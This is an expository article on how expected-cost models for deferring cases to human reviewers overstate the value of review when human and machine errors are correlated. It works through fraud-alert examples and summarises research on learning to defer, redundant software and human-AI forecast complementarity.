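# How anchoring and correlated errors lead expected-cost models to overstate the value of human review

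## How expected-cost models value human review

Banks, hospitals and online platforms let software decide routine cases and pass the rest to people, which is called deferral. A reviewer is the person who decides a deferred case or checks the software's output. Organizations usually choose which cases to send to a reviewer with an expected-cost model. The model weights the cost of each possible error by its probability, adds the costs of review and delay, and compares the total for automation with the total for human review.

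An expected-cost model needs an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy. Designers usually use unaided accuracy, measured on people working without the machine, and they usually assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's. Both choices can inflate the estimated value of review. Cases the machine gets wrong are often hard for people too, so the two sets of errors are correlated. A reviewer who has already seen the machine's answer may also shift towards it, which psychologists call anchoring.

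When a bank gets a fraud alert, for example, it can let a classifier block or release the transaction, or it can pay an analyst to review it. The classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, estimates the probability that the transaction is fraudulent. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) studied such alerts with one classifier and a team of nine analysts. They stress that a missed fraud and a false alarm rarely cost the same, and that analysts can handle only a limited number of alerts. Many earlier models leave out both complications.

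### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

An early solution comes from pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a classifier that may refuse to answer, and worked out how its error rate depends on how often it refuses. The rule needs three costs, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) set out in their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*: the cost of a right answer (usually 0), a wrong answer (often 1) and a refusal (somewhere between the two). With costs of 0 and 1, the expected cost of an answer is the probability that it is wrong. The cost of a refusal is fixed, so the classifier should answer when its probability of error is below that cost and refuse otherwise.

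*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories and a refusal cost of 0.2. The classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and refuses in between. It gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96, because both are above 0.8. A refusal cost above 0.5 would make no sense, because a random guess between two categories has an average cost of only 0.5.

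Chow's rule is optimal only if the classifier's probabilities are the true ones. These probabilities are nearly always estimated from data, so Hendrickx and colleagues recommend fitting the threshold to the classifier's measured true and false positive rates instead. They also note that the refusal cost is constant in most of the literature, although in reality it may vary from case to case.

The constant cost assigned to a refusal has to stand for everything that happens after it. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) gives as examples the price of additional medical tests and the price of routing a telephone call to a customer representative. Neither price depends on whether the doctor or the representative gets the answer right. A designer can add the reviewer's mistakes to the constant, which can raise the threshold for review considerably. Suppose a wrong decision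 on a fraud alert costs 500 and an analyst's time costs 10. If analysts never erred, a refusal would cost 10/500, or 0.02 of an error, and the bank should send analysts every alert where the classifier has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. If analysts err on 10% of alerts, a refusal costs 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, and the threshold rises to 12%.

Using a single constant still assumes that the reviewer is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the constant with the reviewer's expected loss on each case. They called their method learning to defer, because it trains a model to choose which cases to decide and which to pass to a person. Their example is a classifier that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, a skin cancer that lacks the usual dark colour. Under Chow's rule, the classifier declines to decide those cases. But if the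 doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off when the classifier decides despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues also proved that their method reduces to Chow's rule when the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, with Chow's constant equal to that loss plus the penalty for consulting the reviewer.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the method on firmer mathematical ground. Their system pays the classifier's cost on each case that the classifier decides and the expert's cost on each case that it defers. The expert's cost is 1 for a mistake, plus a charge for the query if there is one. With no charge, they showed, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert's probability of being right is at least as high as the probability of the classifier's most likely category. In money, with an error costing L and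 a review costing r (delay included), the rule is:

defer case x when h(x) × L + r < e(x) × L

e(x) is the machine's probability of error on case x, and h(x) is the reviewer's. With the bank's prices, the analyst should get the alert when the classifier's probability of error exceeds the analyst's by more than two percentage points. Alves and colleagues extend the comparison to a team. They estimate how likely each analyst is to be right on each alert, then assign alerts so that nobody exceeds their capacity.

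Some versions also use the estimate of the reviewer's skill to train the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so the classifier doesn't need to fit the cases the expert will take. They illustrate the gain with two groups of cases and a classifier too simple to fit both; the best system gives one group entirely to the expert and fits the classifier to the other. Alves and colleagues object that this leaves the classifier weakest on the cases it is meant to pass on, which is dangerous when analysts are away and the classifier has to decide those cases. An overrated analyst creates a similar problem, because the classifier then passes on cases that the analyst also handles poorly.

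### The error rate after review

"Human review" can mean two arrangements. In learning to defer, the machine passes some cases to a reviewer, whose decision is final. In the other arrangement, the machine answers every case, and the reviewer sees its answer and may override it. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, and call a machine that only advises the person a decision aid.

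One formula covers both. Let e be the machine's error rate on the cases under review. The catch rate, c, is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that are right after review. The wrong-override rate, w, is the share of its right outputs that are wrong after review. An error can survive review because the machine was wrong, with probability e, and the reviewer failed to correct it, with probability 1 − c. Review can also create an error, when the machine was right, with probability 1 − e, and the reviewer spoiled the answer, with probability w. Adding the two gives:

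error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

When more than two answers are possible, a reviewer may reject a wrong output but replace it with a different wrong one. The definition of c does not count this as catching the error.

Review reduces errors only if ec, the share of outputs that are wrong and caught by the reviewer, is larger than (1 − e)w, the share that are right and wrongly overridden. Because a useful machine is right far more often than wrong, even a small w has a large effect. At an error rate of 10%, there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so each percentage point of wrong overrides cancels nine percentage points of catch rate.

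Suppose the reviewer's answer always replaces the machine's, and the reviewer errs at rate h, independently of the machine. When the machine is wrong, the reviewer is right with probability 1 − h, so c = 1 − h. When the machine is right, the reviewer is wrong with probability h, so w = h. The formula becomes eh + (1 − e)h, which equals h. The machine's error rate drops out because nobody uses its answer. Review then saves (e − h) × L per case and costs r, which gives the deferral rule again.

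### A worked example

In a batch of 1,000 fraud alerts, the classifier is wrong on 10%. As before, each error costs 500 and each review costs 10. The bank has found that its analysts are right on 90% of alerts when they work alone, so it assumes they will catch 90% of the classifier's errors. It also assumes they will wrongly change only 2% of the correct outputs, because it expects an analyst who sees a correct answer to have little reason to change it.

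Without review, the bank has 100 errors. The analysts fix 90 of these and miss 10, but they also wrongly change 18 of the 900 correct outputs, which leaves 28 errors.

| | No review | Every alert reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 28 |
| Cost of errors | 50,000 | 14,000 |
| Cost of reviews | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 24,000 |

Review appears to save 26,000. How much of the assumed catch rate could the bank lose before the saving disappeared? The 18 spoiled outputs cost 9,000 and the reviews cost 10,000, so review has to recover 19,000, or 38 errors at 500 each. There are 100 errors to catch, and the break-even catch rate is therefore 38%. In general:

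break-even catch rate = [(1 − e)w + r/L] / e

With the bank's numbers this is (0.018 + 0.02) / 0.10 = 0.38, well below the 90% catch rate. But the saving is more sensitive to wrong overrides, since each percentage point of them costs 4,500, while each point of catch rate is worth 500. With the catch rate still at 90%, an increase in the wrong-override rate from 2% to about 7.8% would eliminate the saving.

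The margin also depends on the classifier's error rate. If the classifier were wrong on 5% of alerts and nothing else changed, the analysts would have to catch 78% of its errors for review to break even. Below an error rate of about 3.9%, even catching every error would not cover the cost of reviewing every alert. Selective deferral partly addresses this by concentrating review on cases where e is high. The values of e, c and w in the formula must then be the ones for those cases.

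Analysts would have to do more than be right 90% of the time to achieve the 90% catch rate and 2% wrong-override rate that the bank assumed. Suppose the same analysts decided all 1,000 alerts afresh and made errors independently of the classifier. Their wrong-override rate would be 10%, and the bank would have spent 10,000 without reducing the final error rate, which would still be 10%. The classifier alone would be wrong on 90 alerts, the analyst alone on another 90, and both on 10. They would therefore disagree on 180 alerts, and each would be right on half of them. To reach the bank's assumed rates, the analysts would have to override the classifier in all 90 disagreements where they are right and accept its decision in 72 of the 90 where they are wrong.

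Analysts would need some way to tell the classifier's correct answers from its incorrect ones. They may be able to do this, since checking a proposed answer can be easier than producing one, and an analyst may have evidence that the classifier lacks. But a test of analysts working alone cannot establish that they can.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The saving of 26,000 rests on four assumptions, each of which enters at a particular step.

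- Unaided accuracy carries over to review. This enters when the bank uses a figure from analysts working alone to set c.
- Average accuracy holds on the cases sent. This enters when one number, h, stands in for h(x) on every alert.
- The reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's. This enters in the step from h to c = 1 − h, where the analyst's chance of error is the same whether or not the classifier has failed.
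- The reviewer has information of their own. This supports the low value of w, and also the hope that h(x) will be below e(x) on the alerts where the classifier is unsure.

Researchers who study deferral mostly estimate human performance from labels that people produced without the machine. A common source is CIFAR-10H, which contains about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Mozannar and Sontag simulate an expert by drawing from these labels, and the simulated expert is right 95.22% of the time. Raman and Yee (2021), in *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, train their model of human performance on the same collection and then adapt it to 11 individual annotators. This makes the estimate more specific to each person, but the annotators still labelled the pictures without seeing a classifier's answer or any hint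 that a picture was difficult for a classifier.

Collecting new data has not necessarily closed the gap. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) gathered new crowd labels for offensive language specifically to test deferral systems. Bondi and colleagues point out that those workers, too, labeled without knowing the machine's prediction or that it had deferred.

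Many of the reviewers in this literature are simulated. Alves and colleagues explain that few large public datasets include decisions from several experts, and that most authors simulate experts by adding errors to existing labels. One of Mozannar and Sontag's simulated experts is perfect on some categories and guesses at random on the rest. Alves and colleagues also simulate their nine fraud analysts, but their analysts' errors depend more realistically on the features of each alert. Their method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, which is evidence of how well it assigns work when reviewers behave as programmed, but not of how a bank's own analysts would behave.

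The practice is still current. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) use four datasets of human labels, including CIFAR-10H, and describe the assumption that "human performance is independent of the deferral policy" as common. Like Bondi and colleagues, they also ran experiments in which people actually received deferred cases. In both studies, the conditions of deferral changed how accurate people were.

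A reviewer's average accuracy can mislead even when the reviewer's behaviour doesn't change. The simulated expert that Mozannar and Sontag built from CIFAR-10H is right on 97.8% of horses and 91.0% of cats. Their best system on this dataset deferred about 48% of the pictures. It was right on 96.29% of all pictures and on 99.2% of those the classifier kept, which implies that the expert was right on only about 93% of the deferred ones. A rival method deferred about a fifth of the pictures, and the same calculation puts the expert's accuracy on those at roughly 91%. Deferring such pictures can still be the better choice, since the classifier might do worse on them, but using the expert's average accuracy of 95% overstates the benefit. Learning to defer is meant to solve this by estimating h(x) for each case, but it works only to the extent that h(x) can be estimated from the labels.

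The assumption that human and machine errors are independent fails in a similar way. In the wildlife photographs that Bondi and colleagues used to set up their deferral system, the task was to say whether an animal was present. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the images and the classifier on 97.2%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.1% of images. But always picking whichever of the two was right would have given 99.4% accuracy, so both were wrong on about 0.6%, more than five times the independent figure. This correlation affects the two review arrangements differently. When the reviewer may override the machine, it lowers c directly, because the reviewer is likely to get the same outputs wrong. When the reviewer's answer replaces the machine's, the final error rate on the cases sent is the reviewer's error rate on them, whether or not the errors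 are correlated. Correlation matters there because the machine sends the cases that are hard for it, and h is higher than average on those cases.

The main reason to expect better results from human review is that the reviewer may have information the classifier lacks. Keswani and colleagues treat such information as what distinguishes a system that includes people from a chain of programs, and both Madras and colleagues and Mozannar and Sontag allow the expert to see extra data. Madras and colleagues, though, chose what extra information to give the simulated decision-maker in their experiments. In one task, predicting whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, it was told whether the defendant went on to reoffend violently, which gives away the answer for those who did. The simulated decision-maker erred on 24% of cases and the baseline classifier on 29%. In a second task, on patients'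 health, the extra fact was the patient's main medical condition, which a real doctor would plausibly know, and the error rates were 16% and 21% respectively. A bank that counts on a similar advantage has to find out what its analysts can see that the classifier cannot, and whether that information helps on the alerts they receive.

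## Why people and machines fail on the same cases

An analyst who never sees the classifier's answer can still be wrong about many of the same alerts, simply because some alerts are hard for both.

People and machines sometimes fail on the same case because the input is poor or ambiguous. In computer-aided mammography, software marks the features on a breast X-ray that a specialist should examine for signs of cancer. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, count every wrong decision by the specialist as a failure, even when a misleading film made it the best decision available. The software analyses the same film, so whatever causes the specialist's error may well cause the software to fail too.

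People and machines can also make the same error when the input is clear but lacks the decisive fact. When a thief uses a stolen card for a small purchase at the owner's usual supermarket, the transaction looks like any other. An analyst who has only the transaction record is no better able than the classifier to spot the fraud.

Machines can also learn people's mistakes, because many train on labels that people assigned. Suppose a bank's analysts have released one kind of fraudulent payment for years, and the customers never complained. The bank's records list those payments as legitimate, so a classifier trained on the records will release similar ones, and so will new analysts who learn the job from the old ones. The bank may not notice even if it tests both, because both would match the records. One-off labelling mistakes have the opposite effect and make a test overcount shared errors.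 If the classifier and the analyst are both right about a mislabelled payment, the bank will count them both as wrong.

### Why separate work doesn't make errors independent

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions to the same specification. If the versions failed independently, two that each failed once in a thousand uses would fail together only once in a million.

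Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that keeping the teams apart is not enough. Their argument starts from the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input x. Later authors call this the difficulty of the input, θ(x). If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives the chance that both fail on an input picked at random:

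P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence would give. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. Otherwise, programs from teams that never communicated will fail together more often than independence predicts.

Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. A program picked at random fails on 0.58% of uses. If two programs picked this way failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of uses, but the actual rate is 0.37%, roughly 110 times higher. One input accounts for 99% of uses, and none of the programs fails on it. When one program fails, the input must therefore be one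 of the difficult ones, and the other program also fails about 64% of the time.

Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases each to see whether the versions failed independently. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This correlation reduced the benefit of using extra versions, but groups of three that decided by majority were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions.

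Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population of programmers, so the same inputs are hard for both. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) modeled teams that use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. An input that is hard under one method may then be easy under the other, and they showed that using different methods makes simultaneous failure less likely.

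A person and a machine work in very different ways, so the more general model is the one that suits human review. Strigini and colleagues applied it to a mammography reader and the software. In the notation of the previous section, e(x) and h(x) are the machine's and the reviewer's probabilities of error on case x, and e and h are their averages. For a case X picked at random:

P(both wrong) = e × h + Cov(e(X), h(X))

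The covariance is the average of e(X) × h(X) minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if the reviewer tends to do worse on the cases where the machine does worse, and negative if the reviewer tends to do better on them. Dividing by e gives the reviewer's error rate on the machine's errors. Subtracting that from 1 gives the catch rate of a reviewer who decides without seeing the machine's answer:

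c = 1 − h − Cov(e(X), h(X)) / e

An expected-cost model that sets c to 1 − h leaves out the last term.

The formula assumes the two parties err independently on any one case. For mammography, this means the reader's chance of noticing a feature depends on the film, not on what the software has marked. Strigini and colleagues doubted this would hold in practice, because readers may treat a feature differently once the software has marked it. The covariance therefore covers only shared failures that exist before the reviewer sees the software's output.

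### An example with easy and hard cases

Suppose 800 of the bank's 1,000 alerts are easy and 200 are hard. The classifier and an analyst working alone each err on 2.5% of the easy alerts and 40% of the hard ones, so each is wrong on 10% of alerts overall, as in the earlier example. Within each group, their errors are independent.

| | Easy alerts | Hard alerts | All alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
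| Classifier wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Analyst wrong | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 0.5 | 32 | 32.5 |

The analyst is wrong on 32.5 of the classifier's 100 errors, so the catch rate is 67.5%, not the 90% the bank assumed. The classifier and the analyst are both wrong on 3.25% of alerts, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, so the covariance is 0.0225. The formula gives the same catch rate, c = 1 − 0.10 − 0.0225/0.10 = 0.675.

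The bank's 90% figure correctly measures the analyst's accuracy over the whole batch, but four fifths of the alerts in it are easy. Among the classifier's errors, 80 out of 100 are hard alerts.

In the earlier calculation, reviewing every alert saved 26,000. If analysts still wrongly override only 2% of correct outputs, the lower catch rate reduces the saving to 14,750. Review is still worthwhile, but the model overstated the saving by more than three quarters.

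Shared difficulty also limits what even a very discerning analyst could achieve. The analyst and the classifier now disagree on 135 alerts, down from 180 when their errors were independent. Even if the analyst resolved every disagreement correctly, 32.5 errors would remain, compared with 10 under independence. On those alerts, both give the same wrong answer, so no disagreement reveals the error.

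### When the machine defers only the hard cases

The bank could try to save money by sending analysts only the 200 hard alerts for a final decision and letting the classifier decide the rest.

An expected-cost model that uses an average error rate of 10% for the analysts would show a large saving from this plan. The classifier is wrong on 80 of the hard alerts, and the model predicts that the analysts will be wrong on 20. Avoiding 60 errors at 500 each saves 30,000. The reviews cost 2,000, so the expected net saving is 28,000.

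The analysts are actually wrong on 40% of these alerts, or 80 of them, the same error rate as the classifier, so the bank has spent 2,000 and gained nothing. In the expected-cost model, the classifier's error rate on the hard alerts is 30 percentage points higher than the analysts', but the true difference is zero.

The expected-cost model overstates the value of review because it applies the analysts' average accuracy to cases that the machine selected for being difficult. This will happen to some degree whenever the reviewer's error rate tends to rise with the machine's. A better classifier can make the overstatement worse, because if the bank improved it on alerts that analysts also find easy, the alerts still deferred would be harder for analysts, on average, than before.

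The analysts' error rate in the example rises from 10% to 40%, which exaggerates the effect to make it visible. In Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with crowd-labelled photographs, the simulated expert's error rate rose from about 5% on all pictures to about 7% on the ones their system deferred. The size of the increase in practice depends on how much difficulty varies between cases and how closely the cases that are hard for people match those that are hard for the machine.

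### Measuring how often errors coincide

The usual summary is the correlation between the two parties' errors, with each case scored 1 for wrong and 0 for right. It is the covariance divided by its scale:

ρ = [P(both wrong) − e × h] / √[e(1 − e) × h(1 − h)]

The correlation ρ is 0 when errors coincide as often as they would by chance, and 1 when the two parties have equal error rates and are wrong on exactly the same cases. In the bank's example, ρ = 0.0225/0.09 = 0.25. Many people would call that weak, but it cuts the catch rate by a quarter, because the catch rate is (1 − h)(1 − ρ) when the parties are equally accurate.

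A related measure, error consistency, starts from the share of cases on which both parties are right or both are wrong. In the example this share is 86.5%, but it would be 82% even if their errors were independent, because both parties are usually right. Error consistency divides the excess, 4.5 points, by the largest possible excess, 18 points, and also comes to 0.25.

The accuracies in the previous section imply a value of about 0.15 on either measure for the wildlife photographs that Bondi and colleagues used. They also imply a catch rate of about 79%, whereas a designer relying on the volunteers' average accuracy would have expected 96%.

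Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures, because the chance of failing together varies from input to input. In the bank's example, the correlation is 0.25 over the whole batch but zero within each group, because it comes entirely from mixing easy and hard alerts. If the bank tested only easy alerts, it would find independent errors and conclude that it had nothing to worry about.

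The mix of cases can also change how people perform. Strigini and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of the women in a screening programme have cancer, while a trial of mammography software includes a much larger share of cancer cases so that it can finish in a reasonable time. They warn that this difference may affect how the people reading the mammograms behave.

### Forecasts by people and language models

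*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compares the errors of people and language models on two prediction tasks. The first used 181 questions about future events and 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench, and OpenAI's GPT-5 gave a probability for each question. The second used 43 social science survey experiments run between 2016 and 2022. People and the smaller model GPT-5-mini both predicted the size of each effect.

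The errors were positively correlated on both tasks, at 0.963 for the forecasts and 0.216 for the experiments. The forecast correlation can be this high simply because both forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome. Two people who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both forecasts would be too high whenever the event didn't happen and too low whenever it did. The sample may also be unusual, because the forecasts were strangely poor. Their mean squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for GPT-5, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The 0.963 can't be used in the catch-rate formula, which requires a correlation calculated from whether each decision was right or wrong.

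The figure for the experiments is more believable but less certain. If each experiment counts as one observation, a sample of 43 is compatible with correlations from about −0.1 to 0.5.

Byun and Wilder then tried to make the model's errors differ from people's by changing the prompt. In some prompts, they told the model to predict the human error and correct for it. In others, they gave it a person's reasoning and requested a different line of argument, or told it to ignore the background information. On the forecasting questions, most prompts in their main comparison left the correlation at 0.966 or higher. The exception was a prompt for an "unreasonable" prediction in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, which lowered the correlation to 0.498.

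The same prompt lowered the correlation on the social-science experiments from 0.216 to −0.338, the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task in which the correlation became negative. The prompt raised the mean squared error of the model's own predictions from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it made them slightly more useful to someone who already had the human predictions. After a statistical adjustment, the human predictions alone had an error of 0.00524. Adding the model's ordinary predictions reduced this to 0.00510, and adding the contrary ones instead reduced it to 0.00490.

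Strigini and colleagues had similarly argued that mammography software could be very useful if it was especially good at finding the cancers human readers most often miss, even if it was much worse at finding the others. A developer who chooses the most accurate model may therefore pass over the one that would help the reviewer most. The forecasting experiment suggests that asking a general-purpose model to be different does not reliably produce such a tool.

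Byun and Wilder prove that someone who knows exactly how their own prediction and the model's relate to the truth can benefit from any new information in the model's output, however correlated the errors are. Someone who is unsure how accurate the model is can still combine the two predictions in a way that is certain to reduce the expected squared error, provided that the errors are not positively correlated and the model's predictions have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, this reduction is guaranteed only if the model is informative enough, and the person's own prediction poor enough, to outweigh the correlation.

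A bank could try to remove that uncertainty by measuring the relationship on past cases, but the measurement may not hold for new ones. Byun and Wilder fitted a combination of human and model predictions on some topics and tested it on a topic they had left out. In the social-science data, this raised the mean squared error on one topic, the credibility of sexual misconduct claims, by 0.00718, which is more than the average error of the adjusted human predictions on their own. On other topics, the combination did at least as well as one fitted to the topic itself.

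### Is there a correlation above which teams cannot win?

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together do better than either does alone. Mark Steyvers and colleagues published a statistical model of it in 2022. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) credit them with showing that complementarity requires a low correlation between the person's errors and the machine's. Guo and colleagues claim to have found the exact correlation above which no rule for combining the two answers and their confidence levels can beat the better of the two.

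Their simplest version sets the correlation threshold for two equally accurate parties at roughly their accuracy, so parties who are right 80% of the time would need a correlation below 0.8. But a footnote limits the underlying formula to accuracies near chance, which is 50% for a yes-or-no decision. At 80% accuracy the full formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The explanation in the text is also inconsistent, because it has more accurate parties needing a lower correlation, while a threshold equal to accuracy would rise with accuracy. A bank whose analysts and classifier are right 90% of the time should not rely on this formula.

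Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, using photographs that Steyvers and colleagues had collected in 16 categories. Pairs with a correlation below the predicted threshold beat their better member by 4.2 percentage points on average. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The data clearly support the weaker claim that low correlation went with larger gains, but a comparison of two groups can't show that the gains stop at a particular value.

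One step of their proof is useful without the threshold. If the parties are equally accurate and have only two answers to choose from, a team can improve on them only where they disagree:

gain in accuracy = share of cases in disagreement × (share of disagreements resolved correctly − ½)

Suppose the bank's analysts could resolve 70% of disagreements correctly. With independent errors, the analysts and the machine disagree on 18% of alerts, and the gain is 3.6 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.25, they disagree on 13.5%, and the gain falls to 2.7 points. If the 70% rate holds, the gain shrinks gradually as correlation rises and disappears only at a correlation of 1. Guo and colleagues reply that disagreements also become harder to resolve as correlation rises, because neither party has much evidence in a larger share of them. That is plausible, but the correlation at which the gain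 disappears would then depend on how well each party's confidence matches its accuracy, and no single threshold would fit every team.

### When the errors differ

The covariance can also be negative, in which case the independence assumption understates the reviewer's value. Suppose the classifier is still wrong on 40% of 200 alerts and on 2.5% of the rest, but the analyst's 200 hard alerts are different ones. Each still has an average error rate of 10%, but they are both wrong on only about 4.4 alerts in 1,000, and the analyst's catch rate is nearly 96%. If the classifier defers the alerts it finds hard, the analyst will be wrong on 2.5% of them rather than the 10% that the expected-cost model predicts.

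Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write that people and AI models often make different kinds of errors, citing work by Geirhos and colleagues from 2021. They also describe a proposed explanation, that people and machines differ in the information they have and in what they can do with it. A difference in ability alone can lead to different errors. For example, an analyst may understand a customer's written explanation that the classifier cannot interpret, while the classifier compares the payment with millions of others.

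People and machines can make different kinds of errors on the same case. Eckhardt and Lee distinguished between programs that give the same wrong output for an input and programs that give different wrong outputs for it. If a radiologist and a program both misdiagnose a scan but name different diseases, their disagreement may prompt someone to order another test, which is an advantage over two identical mistakes. The disagreement doesn't help if the reviewer has to choose between the two answers, since both are wrong. When there are only two possible answers, as in a fraud alert, parties who are both wrong always agree.

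People and machines may miss the same cases even when they use different cues. ecancer's *Radiologists, AI systems show differences in breast cancer screenings* describes a comparison of radiologists with neural networks that read mammograms. When looking for one type of lesion, the radiologists relied mainly on brightness and shape, while the networks used tiny details scattered across the image, mostly outside the areas that the radiologists considered most important. Such networks might find cancers that radiologists miss, but a dense or blurred film could hide both the tiny details and the shape, causing both to miss the same cancer. Measuring how often they fail together would require scoring both on the same films.

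## What a reviewer knows that the machine does not

When a bank pays for a second judgment on a case, it gains only the information that the first judgment lacked. An analyst who reads the same transaction record as the classifier in the same way will reach the same answer, so the bank will learn nothing, but an analyst who phones the customer may learn something that isn't in any record. An expected-cost model will assign both analysts the same value if its only input about them is that each is right 90% of the time when working alone.

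### How many sources a second opinion is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied sources that give numerical estimates, such as two valuers who estimate the price of a house before a bank grants a mortgage. They showed that sources with correlated errors are together worth a smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally precise and the errors of each pair have correlation r, then the equivalent number, which Broomell and Budescu (2009) restate in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, is:

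effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose two valuers are unbiased, each has an expected squared error of σ², and their errors have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates then has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + r)/2. Averaging k such valuers with independent errors would give σ²/k, so the pair is equivalent to k = 2/(1 + r) independent valuers. That is 2 when the errors are uncorrelated, 1.6 at a correlation of 0.25, 1.33 at 0.5, and 1.11 at 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, a bank that pays both valuers the same fee therefore gets a third as much information from the second as from the first.

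Hiring more valuers doesn't solve the problem, because if their errors have a correlation of r, any number of them is worth at most 1/r independent valuers. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that with a correlation of only 0.1, even 100 or 1,000 trials are worth only about ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two.

The same formula roughly estimates what an organization gains by adding more machines. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) puts the average correlation between the errors of nine such judges at about 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. That figure applies to one panel on one set of questions, and other panels could do better or worse.

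Human experts often agree closely too. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five facts to forecast its page sales. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, and other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Some of this agreement may be because the experts were right about the same things, so the correlation between their forecasts doesn't measure the correlation between their errors.

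In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree mainly because the cues they rely on are correlated. If two experts use different cues and make no random mistakes, their judgments will still be as correlated as the cues are. An analyst who checks the delivery address adds little to a classifier that checks the location of the customer's phone if the two locations nearly always match. Random mistakes also lower the correlation between experts, so if a bank finds a low correlation between an analyst and its classifier, the analyst may be careless rather than well informed.

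### A model of overlapping evidence

Clemen and Winkler's formula takes the correlation as given. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the evidence the reviewer and the machine have each seen.

In their main model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, such as the price of the house. Before seeing any evidence, the person has a rough idea of the answer, with precision τ₀. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a more precise estimate has a smaller expected squared error. There is also a large pool of cues, each equal to the true value plus its own random noise. The person averages the cues they have seen, and the machine averages its own selection. All cues are equally informative, so the human's precision τ_H and the machine's precision τ_A are each proportional to the number of cues that party has.

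The precisions of independent sources add, so a person working alone has an expected squared error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the machine alone has 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

If some cues are in both selections, adding all three precisions would count those cues twice. Amin and colleagues measure this information overlap with a coefficient, λ, which is the share of the machine's cues that the person already has. They then remove from the machine's answer the part that the person's own estimate predicts. The remainder is new information, and its precision is:

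τ_new = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

With no overlap, τ_new equals τ_A, because everything the machine reports is new. An ideal user, who knows the overlap and corrects for it, has an expected squared error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_new).

Real users may do worse than this. Amin and colleagues prove that, for squared error and several related measures, the effect of showing someone the machine's answer splits into two parts:

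reduction in error = value of the new information − penalty for misuse

The value of the new information is the reduction in average squared error that an ideal user would achieve with it. The penalty is the average squared distance between the person's final estimate and the ideal user's. If the penalty exceeds that value, the person would have been better off without the machine's answer.

The misuse that Amin and colleagues study in detail is correlation neglect, which means treating two overlapping sources as if they were independent. It can have large effects when the condition is rare. In their example, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient and the other has not yet given a judgment, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If the other then flags the patient too, and their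 judgments are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%. But if both relied on the same shadow on the same scan and always flagged the same patients, the second flag would add nothing and the probability would still be 6.5%. A doctor who neglected the correlation would believe it was 83.1% and might begin treatment.

In the model with numerical estimates, a person with correlation neglect knows how precise each party is but adds the precisions as if no cues were shared. Writing T for τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the expected squared error is:

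error with correlation neglect = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

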